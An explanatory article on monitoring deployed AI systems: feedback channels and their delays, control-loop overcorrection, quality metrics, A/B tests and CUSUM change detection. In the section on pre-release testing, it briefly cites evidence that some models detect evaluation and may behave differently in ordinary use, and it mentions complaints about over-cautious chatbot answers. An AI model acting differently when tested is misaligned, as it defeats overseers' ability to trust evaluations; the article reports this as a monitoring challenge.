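# Feedback channels for monitoring deployed AI systems: metrics, sensors, user reports and their delays

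## What is a feedback channel?

A feedback channel is a route by which information about a deployed AI system's behaviour or effects reaches someone or something that can change the system. Examples include an error-rate graph on an engineer's screen, a customer's complaint, the distance sensor on a driverless car and a hospital's report to a medical regulator. The developer is the organisation that builds or trains the system, and the operator is the one that runs it in a product or service. Sometimes one company does both, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. Engineers usually call collecting and using this information monitoring. Monitoring is older than modern AI, but AI has made it harder because the same input can produce different outputs and a fluent wrong answer triggers no error message.

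A Canadian refund dispute shows how a user report can reach the operator of an AI system. On 11 November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the airline's web page on bereavement travel ruled out claims after the journey. Moffatt bought two tickets, applied for the reduction on 17 November and was still exchanging emails with the airline in February. On 5 February 2023, Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Three days later, a representative conceded that it contained "misleading words" and wrote that the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot. The dates come from the Civil Resolution Tribunal's small-claims ruling in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), which ordered the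 airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars. The ruling does not record how the chatbot worked or whether the airline ever corrected it.

Continuing the example with invented details shows a complete feedback loop. Suppose the airline's support staff tag every complaint that quotes the chatbot. They usually tag two a week, but this week they tag nine. An analyst compares 200 logged answers about refunds with the written policy and finds 60 that contradict it. The head of support switches off refund answers the same afternoon and sends those questions to human agents. Engineers then find that the chatbot has been retrieving a policy document that expired in the spring. They replace the document, retest the chatbot on the same 200 questions and turn refund answers back on. The analyst keeps sampling answers for a month to check that the errors don't return.

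The behaviour in this loop is what the chatbot tells customers. Tagging complaints and sampling logs are the measurement, and the analyst compares the results with the target, which is the written policy. Someone with authority then decides what to do, an action follows, and later samples show whether it worked. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 studies, cites an earlier division of the work into similar steps: "define, measure, assess, act, and control". In the real case, Air Canada had its target in writing from the first day, but the ruling mentions no comparison between that page and the chatbot's answers before a customer's screenshot led to one.

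### Immediate control and slower correction

Switching off refund answers is immediate control, which limits the harm before anyone knows the cause. Operators usually do this by blocking a function or a user, throttling (slowing down) requests, or performing a rollback, which returns the system to an earlier version. Replacing the expired document is correction, which removes the cause. Other corrections include rewriting the chatbot's instructions, retraining the model and redesigning the product. Correction is slower because engineers must first find the cause and then test the change.

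*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined how Microsoft dealt with such incidents between June 2020 and February 2024. Faulty code caused 21.5% of the severe incidents, but code changes ended only 7.6%. Rollbacks ended 15.2%, and 19.7% stopped when the service recovered by itself. Improvised measures ended another 22.4%. In one case, engineers blocked a malicious user who had got round a limit on request size. These shares describe only what ended each incident, and engineers may well have repaired the code afterwards.

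Control also has drawbacks. In the refund example, bereaved customers now have to wait for a human agent, and a rollback can bring back faults that the newer version had fixed.

### Ground truth, proxies and baselines

Ground truth is the outcome or expert judgement that people ultimately use to score a system's output. Each such outcome or judgement is called a label. The label for an answer about refunds might be a policy specialist's verdict, while the label for a prediction about loan repayment is whether the borrower repays or defaults, which may not be known for years.

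Because ground truth is slow or expensive to obtain, operators often rely on a proxy, a quantity that is easier or quicker to measure than the one that matters. Complaints that quote the chatbot are an imperfect proxy for wrong answers, because customers who never learn that the chatbot misled them do not complain, and some people complain about correct answers. Naveed and colleagues note that labels are often unavailable while a system is running, so operators estimate its performance from data drift (a change in the inputs it receives) or from shifts in its predictions. Neither quantity measures whether the predictions are correct.

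A reading means little without a baseline, the normal level of the signal. Nine tagged complaints are alarming only because the usual number is two. A false alarm is an alert raised when nothing relevant has changed, and the number of false alarms depends largely on the threshold the operator chooses. Chen and colleagues describe a Microsoft alarm that went off when more than 4% of calls had failed over the past 60 minutes. A lower threshold or a shorter window would catch some faults sooner but produce more false alarms, which take engineers away from real incidents. Of the generative-AI incidents that Microsoft's monitors reported, 11.0% were false alarms, compared with 3.8% for its other cloud services.

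Averages can also hide a fault. A slice is a subset of traffic or cases that the operator measures separately, such as one server pool, language or patient group. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot handles 10,000 conversations a day and errs in 3% of them, and that 100 of the conversations concern bereavement fares. If all 100 go wrong, the error rate within that slice rises from 3% to 100%, but the overall rate rises only to about 4%, which can look like normal daily variation.

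### Where the time goes

Between the start of a fault and the end of it, time passes in seven stages:

1. The effect appears. A wrong refund answer does no visible damage until the airline refuses the claim.
2. Someone or something records it, in a log, a complaint or a screenshot.
3. Someone, or an automatic monitor, recognises the record as the sign of a fault.
4. Engineers find the cause.
5. A person with authority, or a rule set in advance, decides what to do.
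6. The remedy spreads to every server, installed app or vehicle.
7. Someone verifies that the fault has gone.

The detection delay runs from the start of the fault to the end of stage 3. The correction delay runs from there to the end of stage 6, when the remedy has taken effect everywhere. Verification takes additional time, and engineers may have to return to stage 4 as a result. Immediate control lets an operator postpone the search for a cause.

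In the Air Canada case, the airline received the screenshot 86 days after the chatbot gave its answer, and made its admission three days later. The detection delay was therefore at least 89 days, and could have been longer if the chatbot had given other customers the same answer earlier.

If a fault affects *r* people a day, takes *D* days to detect and then *C* days to correct, it affects roughly *r* × (*D* + *C*) people. For example, at 100 people a day, with 20 days to detect the fault and 30 to correct it, 5,000 people receive a wrong answer. Blocking the function one day after detection cuts the number to 2,100, but no measure taken after detection can bring it below 2,000, which is why the early stages deserve attention. Delay can also make the loop unstable when operators keep adjusting a system based on out-of-date readings.

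Measurements of these stages are hard to find. Chen and colleagues divide the work into detection, triage (finding the responsible team), diagnosis and mitigation. Engineers and customers reported 38.3% of Microsoft's generative-AI incidents, and automatic monitors detected the rest. In the company's other cloud services, people reported 13.7% of incidents. Staff reassigned 14.3% of the human-reported incidents to another team, compared with about 9% of those detected by monitors. Mitigation took about 70% longer for generative-AI incidents than for those in the other services, a ratio calculated from relative units because Microsoft did not release the actual times. All the data come from one company. They end in early 2024, and nearly half of the generative-AI services were still in development or preview, so the gap may have narrowed since.

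### The channels compared

Each delay in the table is the time from an event to a usable signal. The delays are order-of-magnitude estimates based on how each channel works, not measurements. Actual delays also depend on how often someone checks the channel.

| Channel | Who holds it | What it observes | Typical order of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metrics | Operator, or the company that hosts the model | Failure rates, response times, volumes, shifts in inputs and outputs | Minutes to days |
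| True outcomes | Operator, or whoever records the outcome, such as a hospital or a lender | Whether a prediction or answer proved right | Days to years; sometimes never |
| Checks on live traffic | Operator or developer, using human reviewers or automated graders (models or classifiers that score outputs) | The content of conversations and the actions of agents | Seconds to days |
| Sensors | Operator or manufacturer of a physical system | Position, speed, distance, temperature and similar quantities | Milliseconds to minutes |
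| User reports | Operator's support desk, sometimes the developer | Faults that users notice and take the trouble to describe | Hours to months |
| Ratings | Operator of the application, sometimes the developer | Whether users liked an answer | Seconds for one rating; days or weeks for a trend |
| Incident reports | Operator, developer, regulators, public databases | Harm and near misses, often with an account of the cause | Days to years |

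Among channels that track a chatbot's answers, the faster ones tend to measure things further from the harm. A failure-rate metric can reveal an outage within the hour, but it stays flat when a chatbot misstates a refund policy. In Microsoft's data, the model's output was at fault in 14.5% of severe incidents, and users often spotted these faults. Reports from outside the operator can reveal more problems. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out that public incident databases, which draw on media coverage and public disclosures, can include cases that a provider's own monitoring misses. In British health care, NHS guidance encourages anyone with evidence of a device failure to report it to the regulator, the MHRA, through its Yellow Card scheme.

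### Why tests before release do not suffice

Monitoring catches some faults that better testing would have found. A test with the right question, for example, would have exposed the fault in Air Canada's chatbot before any customer used it. But even careful testing misses some faults. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, March 2026), report AI 800-4 of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), observes that controlled tests omit most of the variety of real use and that a generative model may respond differently each time to the same input. It also cites evidence that some models can detect when they are being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in ordinary use.

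Tests can also miss rare faults simply because a system has far more users than test cases. If a fault occurs in one conversation in 10,000, for example, a test of 1,000 independent conversations will miss it about 90% of the time (0.9999 to the power of 1,000 is roughly 0.905). At 100,000 conversations a day, the deployed system will produce it about ten times daily.

Systems also change once people put them to use. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) note in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* that connecting a model to other tools can extend its capabilities in unpredictable ways. The conditions around a system can also change while the system stays the same. The chapter *Evaluation and Monitoring* cites a 2021 finding by Finlayson and colleagues that the COVID-19 pandemic had disrupted a wide range of clinical models. Patients, treatments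 and record-keeping in 2020 no longer resembled the models' training data. The changes included both data drift and concept drift, which is a change in the relation between inputs and correct outputs. The models kept issuing predictions with the same apparent confidence, and no test run in 2019 could have revealed the problem.

### NIST AI 800-4 and the partial view

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation began its report with 23 papers, from which reviewers drafted a set of monitoring categories. They also had three language models propose categories from the papers' abstracts, and staff revised the draft after considering both sets. In April and May 2025 the centre held three online workshops, one for federal agencies (33 attendees), one for outside experts (26) and one for NIST's AI Consortium (157). The report gives a total of over 250 participants, but these figures add up to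 216. Two reviewers sorted the participants' remarks by theme, while the literature review grew to 87 papers. The report organizes what practitioners say and write about monitoring, but it does not measure how common each difficulty is or how well any method works.

The six categories are easiest to grasp from the refund chatbot:

- Functionality: does it still give correct answers?
- Operations: does it respond reliably on every server?
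- Human factors: are its answers good and transparent enough for customers to use?
- Security: can an attacker manipulate or misuse it?
- Compliance: does it keep to consumer law and other rules?
- Large-scale impacts: do its wider effects promote what the report calls human flourishing?

Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop remarks than of the literature, while the reverse was true for security. Rao and colleagues suggest that the gap in human factors, along with the long list of difficulties in that category, may mean researchers have neglected how people and AI systems interact.

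They also report that developers and operators each see only part of a deployed system. Their evidence is testimony from attendees and earlier publications, but the structure of the industry makes the claim plausible. Stein and colleagues cite Duolingo Max, a language-learning application that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4. The application's maker receives its users' data. The company that hosts the model also processes those data, though its customers often expect it not to look at them. The later effects of an answer on someone's life may not appear in either company's records. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) counts people who suffer discrimination in a job interview among those affected, and they may never have used the application involved.

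Operators seldom know what data the developer trained the model on or how its components work. Legal and commercial obstacles make it hard for the two sides to share what they know, because activity logs may contain personal data and developers have promised privacy to business customers. The EU's AI Act is meant to bring the two sides' knowledge together. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), it requires operators of high-risk systems to monitor them in use, keep their logs, and notify the provider of a serious incident before notifying the authorities.

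Even that link is missing when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that define it, for anyone to download. People can then run copies on their own machines, where no central host collects logs, and the developer cannot roll those copies back.

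## Why do delays make a system harder to correct?

Late information prolongs a fault and can lead an operator to make it worse. An operator acting on an old reading may correct an error that an earlier adjustment has already removed, which pushes the system off target in the opposite direction. This can happen even when every reading is accurate and every response looks sensible at the time.

These loops rely on negative feedback, in which a controller measures how far a system has strayed from its target and pushes it back. A thermostat does this when it turns on the heating in a cold room. The controller can also be a person, a team or a program. A controller's gain is how strongly it responds to a reading. At a gain of 0.5, a controller that reads an error of 10 units makes a correction of 5 units.

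### A loop with old readings

A short recurrence, a formula that gives each value from earlier ones, shows how gain and delay interact:

x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t−d)

Here x is the error relative to the target, t counts the steps (weeks, say), k is the gain and d is the age of the reading in steps. At each step the controller subtracts a fraction k of the error from d steps ago.

With a fresh reading, d is 0 and the formula becomes x(t+1) = (1 − k)·x(t). A gain of 1 removes the whole error in one step. Gains between 1 and 2 overshoot the target by less each time, and gains above 2 overshoot by more each time. If the reading is one step old, a gain of 1 no longer removes the error. Starting from 10, the error goes to 0, −10, −10, 0, 10, 10 and then repeats this cycle indefinitely.

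With a delay of d steps, the loop settles only if the gain k lies between 0 and 2cos(dπ/(2d+1)). The upper limit is 2 for d = 0, 1 for d = 1, 0.618 for d = 2 and 0.445 for d = 3. For longer delays it is close to π/(2d+1), so doubling the delay roughly halves the gain an operator can safely use. Matsunaga (1999), in *The asymptotic stability of xₙ₊₁ − xₙ + Axₙ₋ₖ = 0*, credits the result to Levin and May (1976) and Kuruklis (1994) and extends it to pairs of quantities.

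In the proof, the error is assumed to be multiplied by the same factor, λ, at every step, which turns the recurrence into λ^(d+1) − λ^d + k = 0. The loop settles if every root of this equation, real or complex, has a magnitude below 1. As k rises from 0, a root first reaches a magnitude of 1 at the stated limit, where the error oscillates forever with a period of 4d + 2 steps.

This example uses invented numbers. An operator adjusts a moderation filter once a week, but human reviewers need two weeks to judge a sample of its decisions, so d is 2. The filter has been 10 units too strict for some time. The table shows the error over eight weekly adjustments at two gains. Positive errors mean the filter is too strict, and negative errors mean it is too lenient.

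| Adjustment | Reading, k = 0.8 | Error afterwards | Reading, k = 0.2 | Error afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 10 | 8 |
| 2 | 10 | −6 | 10 | 6 |
| 3 | 10 | −14 | 10 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | −15.6 | 8 | 2.4 |
| 5 | −6 | −10.8 | 6 | 1.2 |
| 6 | −14 | 0.4 | 4 | 0.4 |
| 7 | −15.6 | 12.9 | 2.4 | −0.1 |
| 8 | −10.8 | 21.5 | 1.2 | −0.3 |

At a gain of 0.8, the first adjustment corrects 8 of the 10 units of error. The operator can't see this because the next two readings still describe the filter as it was before any change, so the operator loosens it by 8 units twice more, for a total of 24. The fourth reading, 2, comes from the week after the first adjustment, so the operator loosens the filter again, although it is already 14 units too lenient. The operator starts tightening only at the fifth adjustment, and then tightens too far because the readings are still out of date. After the thirteenth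 adjustment, the filter is 32 units too lenient.

At a gain of 0.2, the three adjustments made before any effect is visible add up to only 6 units. When the effect of the first one appears in the readings, some of the original error remains, and the corrections shrink along with the readings. The filter overshoots by at most 0.4 units, but correction takes longer, and the filter is still 4 units too strict after three weeks.

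Besides lowering the gain, an operator can keep a list of recent adjustments and subtract from the latest reading those it doesn't yet reflect. In the example, the second reading of 10 minus the 8 units already removed leaves 2, the true current error. If the filter responds as the operator expects and nothing else disturbs it, the loop then behaves as if it had no delay, and even a gain of 1 is safe.

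The recurrence assumes that readings contain no random error. Real samples of moderation decisions fluctuate, and a high gain makes the operator respond to those fluctuations with large adjustments. The recurrence also assumes that nothing outside the loop changes, although users change what they post when a filter changes, and that the response is proportional at every size, although real filters have limits. It describes repeated tuning of one quantity, such as a blocking threshold, a refusal rate or a lender's cut-off score, so it doesn't fit many faults in AI systems. The refund chatbot, for example, needed its expired policy document replaced once, not a series of adjustments.

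### Sterman's beer game

People overcorrect in this way in experiments. The best-known evidence comes from the Beer Distribution Game, which MIT developed to teach management students about economic dynamics. Sterman (1987) analysed the game in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, a working paper that appeared as a journal article in 1989.

Four players run a beer supply chain as retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Each week they fill incoming orders and decide how much beer to order from the next player up the chain, while the factory decides how much to brew. Orders and deliveries take weeks to arrive. Only the retailer sees customer demand, and the players aren't allowed to talk to each other. Each case in stock costs 50 cents a week, and each case on back order costs a dollar. The only outside disturbance is a change in customer demand, which rises from four cases a week to eight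 in week 5 and stays there.

Sterman collected 48 games over four years and kept the 11 with consistent handwritten records, which slightly favoured people who played well. The 44 remaining players included students and company executives. The game is too complex to calculate perfect play, so he simulated a simple ordering rule with the same limits on information and searched for its cheapest settings, which gave a benchmark of $204. The teams averaged $2,028, about ten times as much. Perfect play might cost less than $204, so the gap between the teams and the true optimum is at least that large.

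The costs came from swings in orders and stock. Stocks ran down, players ordered more, and the beer arrived after they had already ordered too much. Factory orders peaked at an average of 32 cases a week, four times what customers were buying.

To find out why, Sterman fitted a formula to each player's orders:

order = expected demand + α × (desired level − stock − β × beer on order)

The parameter α is the gain, and β is the share of the beer already on order that the player takes into account, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The formula explained 71% of the variation in orders on average. In the simulation, costs were lowest when both parameters were 1, meaning that the player made a full correction each week and counted every outstanding order. The players' average β was 0.34, and only five of the 44 had a value above two-thirds. Sterman compares players with a low β to a diner who is still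 hungry because the first meal hasn't come, and so orders another each time the waiter passes.

Two factory players show the effect of this difference. The player on team Grizzly had an α of 0.65 and a β of 0. When the distributor's orders jumped, this player ordered about two-thirds of the shortfall each week for three weeks before any of the new beer arrived. Production orders reached 50 cases a week, and the stock later rose to 69 cases with hardly any demand for them. Making three corrections before seeing the result of any corresponds to d = 2 in the recurrence, where 0.65 is just over the limit of 0.618. The match is loose because the game has rules that the recurrence lacks, such as a ban on negative orders. The factory player on team Suds faced an even larger surge but counted all the beer on order. That player cut orders before the backlog peaked, and the factory's orders swung less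 than the distributor's.

Afterwards, Sterman asked the players to sketch customer demand. Most drew a wave that rose to a peak of 12 to 40 cases and then collapsed, and few thought their own decisions had caused the swings. They believed better demand forecasts would have helped, but players who ignored their outstanding orders would have ordered too much even with a perfect forecast.

Later work supports the behavioural explanation. In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, Croson and Donohue (2006) removed the usual operational causes, and every player knew the distribution of demand, but the swings still grew from retailer to factory. In a second treatment, summarised in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), sharing stock figures along the chain reduced the swings but did not eliminate them.

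### From breweries to AI teams

Sterman's players ran a simulated brewery, so applying the result to a team that runs a chatbot or a credit model is an argument by analogy. Some differences favour the AI team. Its members can talk to each other, software changes leave a record, and a rollback can undo an adjustment within minutes, whereas beer already ordered keeps arriving. Sterman himself doubted that real managers forget what they have on order. He thought the problem in the wider economy was that each firm knows its own pending orders but not those of its competitors.

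That version of the problem seems more likely in AI operations. Suppose that complaints about over-cautious answers lead one team to loosen a chatbot's instructions, a second to raise the threshold of its safety filter and the developer to ship a retrained model. Each change may be reasonable for a team that doesn't know about the other two, but together they have the same effect as a high gain. A shared log of pending changes would help more than a better graph of complaints. The players' habit of blaming customers is a risk for AI teams too, because real users do change their behaviour and are therefore easy to blame. If a measure swings with a period of about 4d + 2 steps, the team has reason to check its own adjustments first.

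The controller may be an AI system. Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, gave all four roles in the beer game to language models. Without shared information, many older models incurred about ten times the costs of human teams. The best arrangement, a small reasoning model with tuned instructions, shared data and limits on its orders, cut costs by up to 80% relative to student teams at Georgia Tech. But even when average results were good, the same model in the same game could order very differently from one run to the next, and these differences grew further up the supply chain and over time.

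A fixed budget effectively restrained the agents by preventing one that had run out of stock from placing a huge order. A similar cap on weekly changes to the moderation filter would limit the size of its swings but would not end them at a gain of 0.8. The study is about ordering beer, so it is only indirect evidence about agents that tune other AI systems.

### Acting on an outdated picture

STAMP, a general theory of accidents by the MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson, is built around the control loop. A controller decides what to do using a model of the system, which Leveson calls a process model (or a mental model if the controller is human), and feedback keeps that model up to date. An accident can follow when the model no longer matches reality, and Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, lists incorrect, missing and delayed feedback among the reasons for a mismatch.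 This can happen even when every component works as its designers intended, because the controller is giving commands that would suit a different situation.

Her main example is the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance and warming it with ethylbenzene. They thought it was heating too slowly, and because their displays didn't show how fast the temperature was rising, they added heat when there was already too much. The reactor also had too few temperature sensors to reveal the hotspots forming inside it. A protective device then closed the gas outlet, as designed, to keep liquid out of the flare, and the pressure rose until the reactor exploded.

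The operators also relied on a much older mistaken belief, shared by everyone involved, that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. Tests had once shown this to be true, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated them. The operators were therefore wrong about the reactor's last few minutes because they lacked a reading, and their knowledge of its chemistry was years out of date. The operator of an AI system can make both kinds of error, for example by relying on last week's error rate and on a safety test of a model that the developer has since replaced.

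Leveson worked from the official accident report, and she acknowledges that some of the reasons for management's decisions are guesswork. The Moerdijk case also supports her point about missing feedback more directly than her point about delay. Delay fits more clearly into STAMP's list of unsafe commands, given in lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare: a necessary command that nobody gives, an unsafe command, a potentially safe command given too early or too late, and one that stops too soon or goes on too long. In the filter example, the operator was right to loosen the filter in the first week but kept loosening it for too long.

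### Known and unknown delays

A constant delay is the easiest to handle. If readings are always two weeks old, the operator knows which adjustments they reflect and can allow for those made since. When the delay varies, the operator cannot tell whether an unchanged reading means that the fix failed or that its effect has not reached the data yet.

Variation in the delay can also make a safe gain unsafe. Suppose the filter's operator uses a gain of 0.5, which is below the limit of 0.618 for two-week-old readings. If the reviewers fall behind and the readings become three weeks old, the limit falls to 0.445 and the same gain makes the swings grow. The operator may have caused the extra delay, since a stricter filter produces more appeals and a longer queue for the reviewers.

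The beer game offers weak evidence of the same effect. The factory's delay was constant, while the wholesaler and distributor waited longer when their suppliers ran out. The factory's stock varied over an average range of 73 cases, compared with 88 for the wholesaler and 94 for the distributor. Sterman attributes the factory's smaller range to a delay that was both constant and shorter, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

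Operators can reduce uncertainty about how old each reading is by recording both the date of the events it describes and the date it arrived. If the age still varies, the cautious choice is a gain that is safe at the longest plausible delay.

### When to wait and when to act

When an error is tolerable, it is often better to make one adjustment and then wait for the first reading that could reflect it. If the filter's operator keeps the gain of 0.8 but adjusts only every third week, the errors run 2, 2, 2, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.08, because the operator now bases each adjustment on a reading of the filter's current state. The error shrinks faster than it does with weekly adjustments at a gain of 0.2, although the operator acts a third as often.

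Waiting is unacceptable when serious or irreversible harm would build up in the meantime. Suppose a chatbot answers questions about medicines, and its operator sees a 20% chance that it is giving wrong doses to 50 people a day. A conclusive review will take five days. Waiting would lead to an expected 50 wrong doses (0.2 × 50 × 5), while switching the function off would require 400 people a day, or 2,000 in all, to ring a pharmacist. Most operators would switch it off, even though the chatbot is probably giving correct doses. In a driverless car, the time available to respond may be a fraction of a second, so the braking loop has to run on the vehicle.

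Switching a function off avoids overcorrection because the action doesn't depend on the size of the error. The operator moves the system to a state whose risks are known and can then wait for evidence before making a finer correction. Old readings can still mislead the operator after the stop. Complaints may arrive weeks or months after the answers they concern, as the Air Canada case showed, and an operator who sorts them by arrival date could conclude that the stop had failed. The disabled function also produces no new answers to sample, so the evidence for turning it back on has to come from tests or a small trial.

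## How soon can a metric show that quality has fallen?

The moderation filter's weekly readings were late but exact. Real metrics also fluctuate at random, so an operator needs time to collect enough observations to distinguish a fault from chance. If a fault spoils only a small share of answers, it may take months to show up in the average, even when the operator grades a thousand answers a day.

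### Service telemetry

Service telemetry is data that servers emit about their own operation, such as how many requests fail, how long responses take and how much computing capacity is in use. It covers every request and takes few resources to collect, but a wrong answer that arrives quickly counts as a success on all these measures. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and industry sources, calls such cases silent failures, because the system stays available and returns technically valid responses while its accuracy, fairness or safety deteriorates. Operational performance is among the properties that these sources monitor most often, but only two of them monitor concept drift.

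Telemetry can even improve as quality falls. On 4 March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort of Claude Code, its programming agent, because long thinking sometimes made the interface look frozen. Responses came faster, and a graph of response times would have shown only that benefit, but users complained that the agent seemed less intelligent. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. It had found a slight loss of quality in its own tests beforehand, according to its *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, so the change was a misjudged trade-off.

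Some quality faults do show up in telemetry. Later that March, a bug affected Claude Code sessions that had been idle for over an hour, making it discard its earlier reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. The affected requests also missed the cache, a store of earlier processing that saves computation on repeated requests. Anthropic believes this explains why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. An alarm on cache misses might have pointed to the bug before anyone complained of forgetfulness. Changes in answer length, refusals or repeated questions can be similar clues, although none of them proves that the answers have got worse.

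### Benchmarks on the live system

An operator can measure quality directly by sending the live system a fixed set of tasks with known answers every hour or day and comparing the score with a baseline. Because the tasks stay the same, a change in what users ask cannot affect the score. After a serious fault, Anthropic promised in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) to run such evaluations continuously on its production systems.

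An unchanged benchmark score is weak evidence against a complaint about something the benchmark doesn't test. In April 2026 Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's instructions that limited the length of its replies, after several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. One evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3% drop, and the company removed the line four days after releasing it. Its evaluations had also failed at first to reproduce earlier faults. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that the company's early statements implied that nothing was wrong and users were largely to blame.

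The benchmark's requests must also reach the faulty part of the system. If 0.8% of requests go to faulty servers, a run of 500 tasks will send about four of them there. It may send none if the system keeps each session on one server and the run uses only a few sessions.

Small benchmarks are noisy too. An agent that normally passes 60% of tasks will score between about 46% and 74% on most runs of 50 independent tasks. Reusing the same tasks in each run reduces this noise, because differences in their difficulty cancel out, but the agent's randomness remains.

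An operator that rents a model from a developer can check cheaply whether the model has changed. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that requests a single token repeatedly and compares the average logarithms of these probabilities over time. The method detected changes as small as one step of further training, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. It can't show whether a change made the model worse, so it is best used to trigger a full benchmark run.

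### Task success and A/B tests

Task success measures whether people got what they came for, such as a completed booking or a working program. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, counts a session as successful if the person achieves the goal and there is verifiable evidence, such as passing tests or work saved to the project.

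Such evidence is still a proxy for quality. The benchmark SWE-bench uses automated tests to judge repairs to real software. In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, reports that project maintainers rejected many AI-written repairs that had passed those tests. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the reference solutions, so METR used that figure as its baseline. Success rates can also fall when users start attempting harder tasks, even if the system is no worse.

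An A/B test separates the effect of a change from other shifts in the metric. The operator randomly assigns users to the current version (A) or the changed version (B) and compares one metric between the two groups over the same period. News events, holidays and harder questions affect both groups alike, so a difference too large to be chance probably comes from the change. The operator assigns users instead of single requests because someone who uses both versions may carry habits from one to the other. The operator should choose the metric and the number of users before the test starts.

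The comparison cannot reveal faults that both groups share, such as a failing server pool, faults that begin after the test ends, or harm that takes longer than the test to appear. The chosen metric may also be misleading. If version B ends conversations early with confident wrong answers, the share of conversations that users close without asking for a human agent may rise, which would look like an improvement.

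### How many outputs must the operator grade?

Suppose the normal failure rate is p, and the operator grades n outputs to check whether it has risen. If nothing has changed, the observed rate varies around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)/n). Setting the alarm line 1.645 standard deviations above p limits false alarms to 5%. To catch a rise of δ 80% of the time, the new average, p + δ, has to lie a further 0.842 standard deviations above that line. The rise must therefore equal 1.645 + 0.842 standard deviations, which gives

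n ≈ (1.645 + 0.842)² · p(1−p) / δ²

In this example, the system normally fails on 10% of outputs, and faulty servers fail on 30%. These failure rates are invented, but the traffic shares come from a real routing fault in Claude in 2025, which affected 0.8% of traffic at its start and 16% in its worst hour.

| What the operator measures | Failure rate during the fault | Rise in percentage points | Graded outputs needed |
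|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic, 0.8% of it faulty | 10.16% | 0.16 | about 217,000 |
| All traffic, 16% of it faulty | 13.2% | 3.2 | about 540 |
| The faulty pool alone | 30% | 20 | 25 |

An exact calculation gives 25 for the last row, with an alarm at six or more failures. The formula gives only 14, but it is too rough for such small samples.

Healthy traffic dilutes the fault, and the number of graded outputs needed to detect it grows with the square of the dilution, so an affected share 20 times smaller requires 400 times as many. At 1,000 graded outputs a day, the fault would take about seven months to show at a 0.8% share and about half a day at 16%. Measuring the faulty server pool separately helps even if the operator can't choose which outputs to grade. At the 0.8% share, a random sample of about 3,100 outputs will contain roughly 25 from that pool, and the operator can identify them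 if each record includes the server that produced the answer.

Grading 217,000 outputs with a strong automated grader would cost about $340, at the price of $0.00156 per call that Li (2026) gives in *Who Drifted*. Precision is the harder problem, because a change of 0.16 percentage points in the grader's own strictness would look exactly like the fault.

The formula also treats the baseline as known. In an A/B test both rates are uncertain, so each group needs about twice as many outputs as the formula gives, or about four times as many in total. Detecting a rise from 10% to 11% takes about 5,600 graded outputs with a known baseline, and about 11,000 in each group with an A/B test.

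### The CUSUM procedure

The sample-size formula describes a single test, but a fault can start at any time. The cumulative sum procedure, or CUSUM, is a running test for a change at an unknown moment. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) credits it to Page, who published it in 1954. To watch for a rise in failures from 10% to 15%, the operator proceeds as follows:

1. Start a running sum at zero.
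2. After each graded output, add the logarithm of how much likelier that result is at a 15% failure rate than at 10%. A failure adds ln(0.15/0.10), or 0.405. A success adds ln(0.85/0.90), which is −0.057.
3. If the sum falls below zero, reset it to zero.
4. Raise an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold, h.

About seven successes cancel one failure. The normal rate is nine successes per failure, so the sum tends to fall back to zero. At a 15% failure rate, it rises by 0.0122 per output on average. Without the reset, a long healthy period would build up a large negative sum that a new fault would first have to cancel.

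With h = ln 10,000, or 9.21, the expected delay is roughly 9.21/0.0122, or about 750 graded outputs. At 100 graded outputs a day, the alarm takes more than a week. At 10,000 a day, it takes less than two hours, plus the time spent on grading. If every output fails, the alarm comes after 23 outputs.

A general result guarantees an average of at least e^h outputs between false alarms, which is 10,000 here. This guarantee is very cautious, since a closer calculation for this example gives an average of about 1.1 million. An operator who accepts an average of 10,000 could lower h to about 4.5 and detect the fault after roughly 300 outputs. Setting the threshold by calculation or simulation is therefore better than relying on the guarantee.

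If the two failure rates are correct, no other procedure gives a shorter worst-case delay for the same average time between false alarms. But the procedure can fail badly if the baseline is wrong. In this example, the sum drifts upward whenever the failure rate exceeds about 12.4%. If the true normal rate is 13% but the operator estimated 10% from too small a sample, the alarm will keep going off although nothing has changed. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) reports the same weakness in simulations of medical models, where a CUSUM reached its target false-alarm rate only as the clean baseline data set grew.

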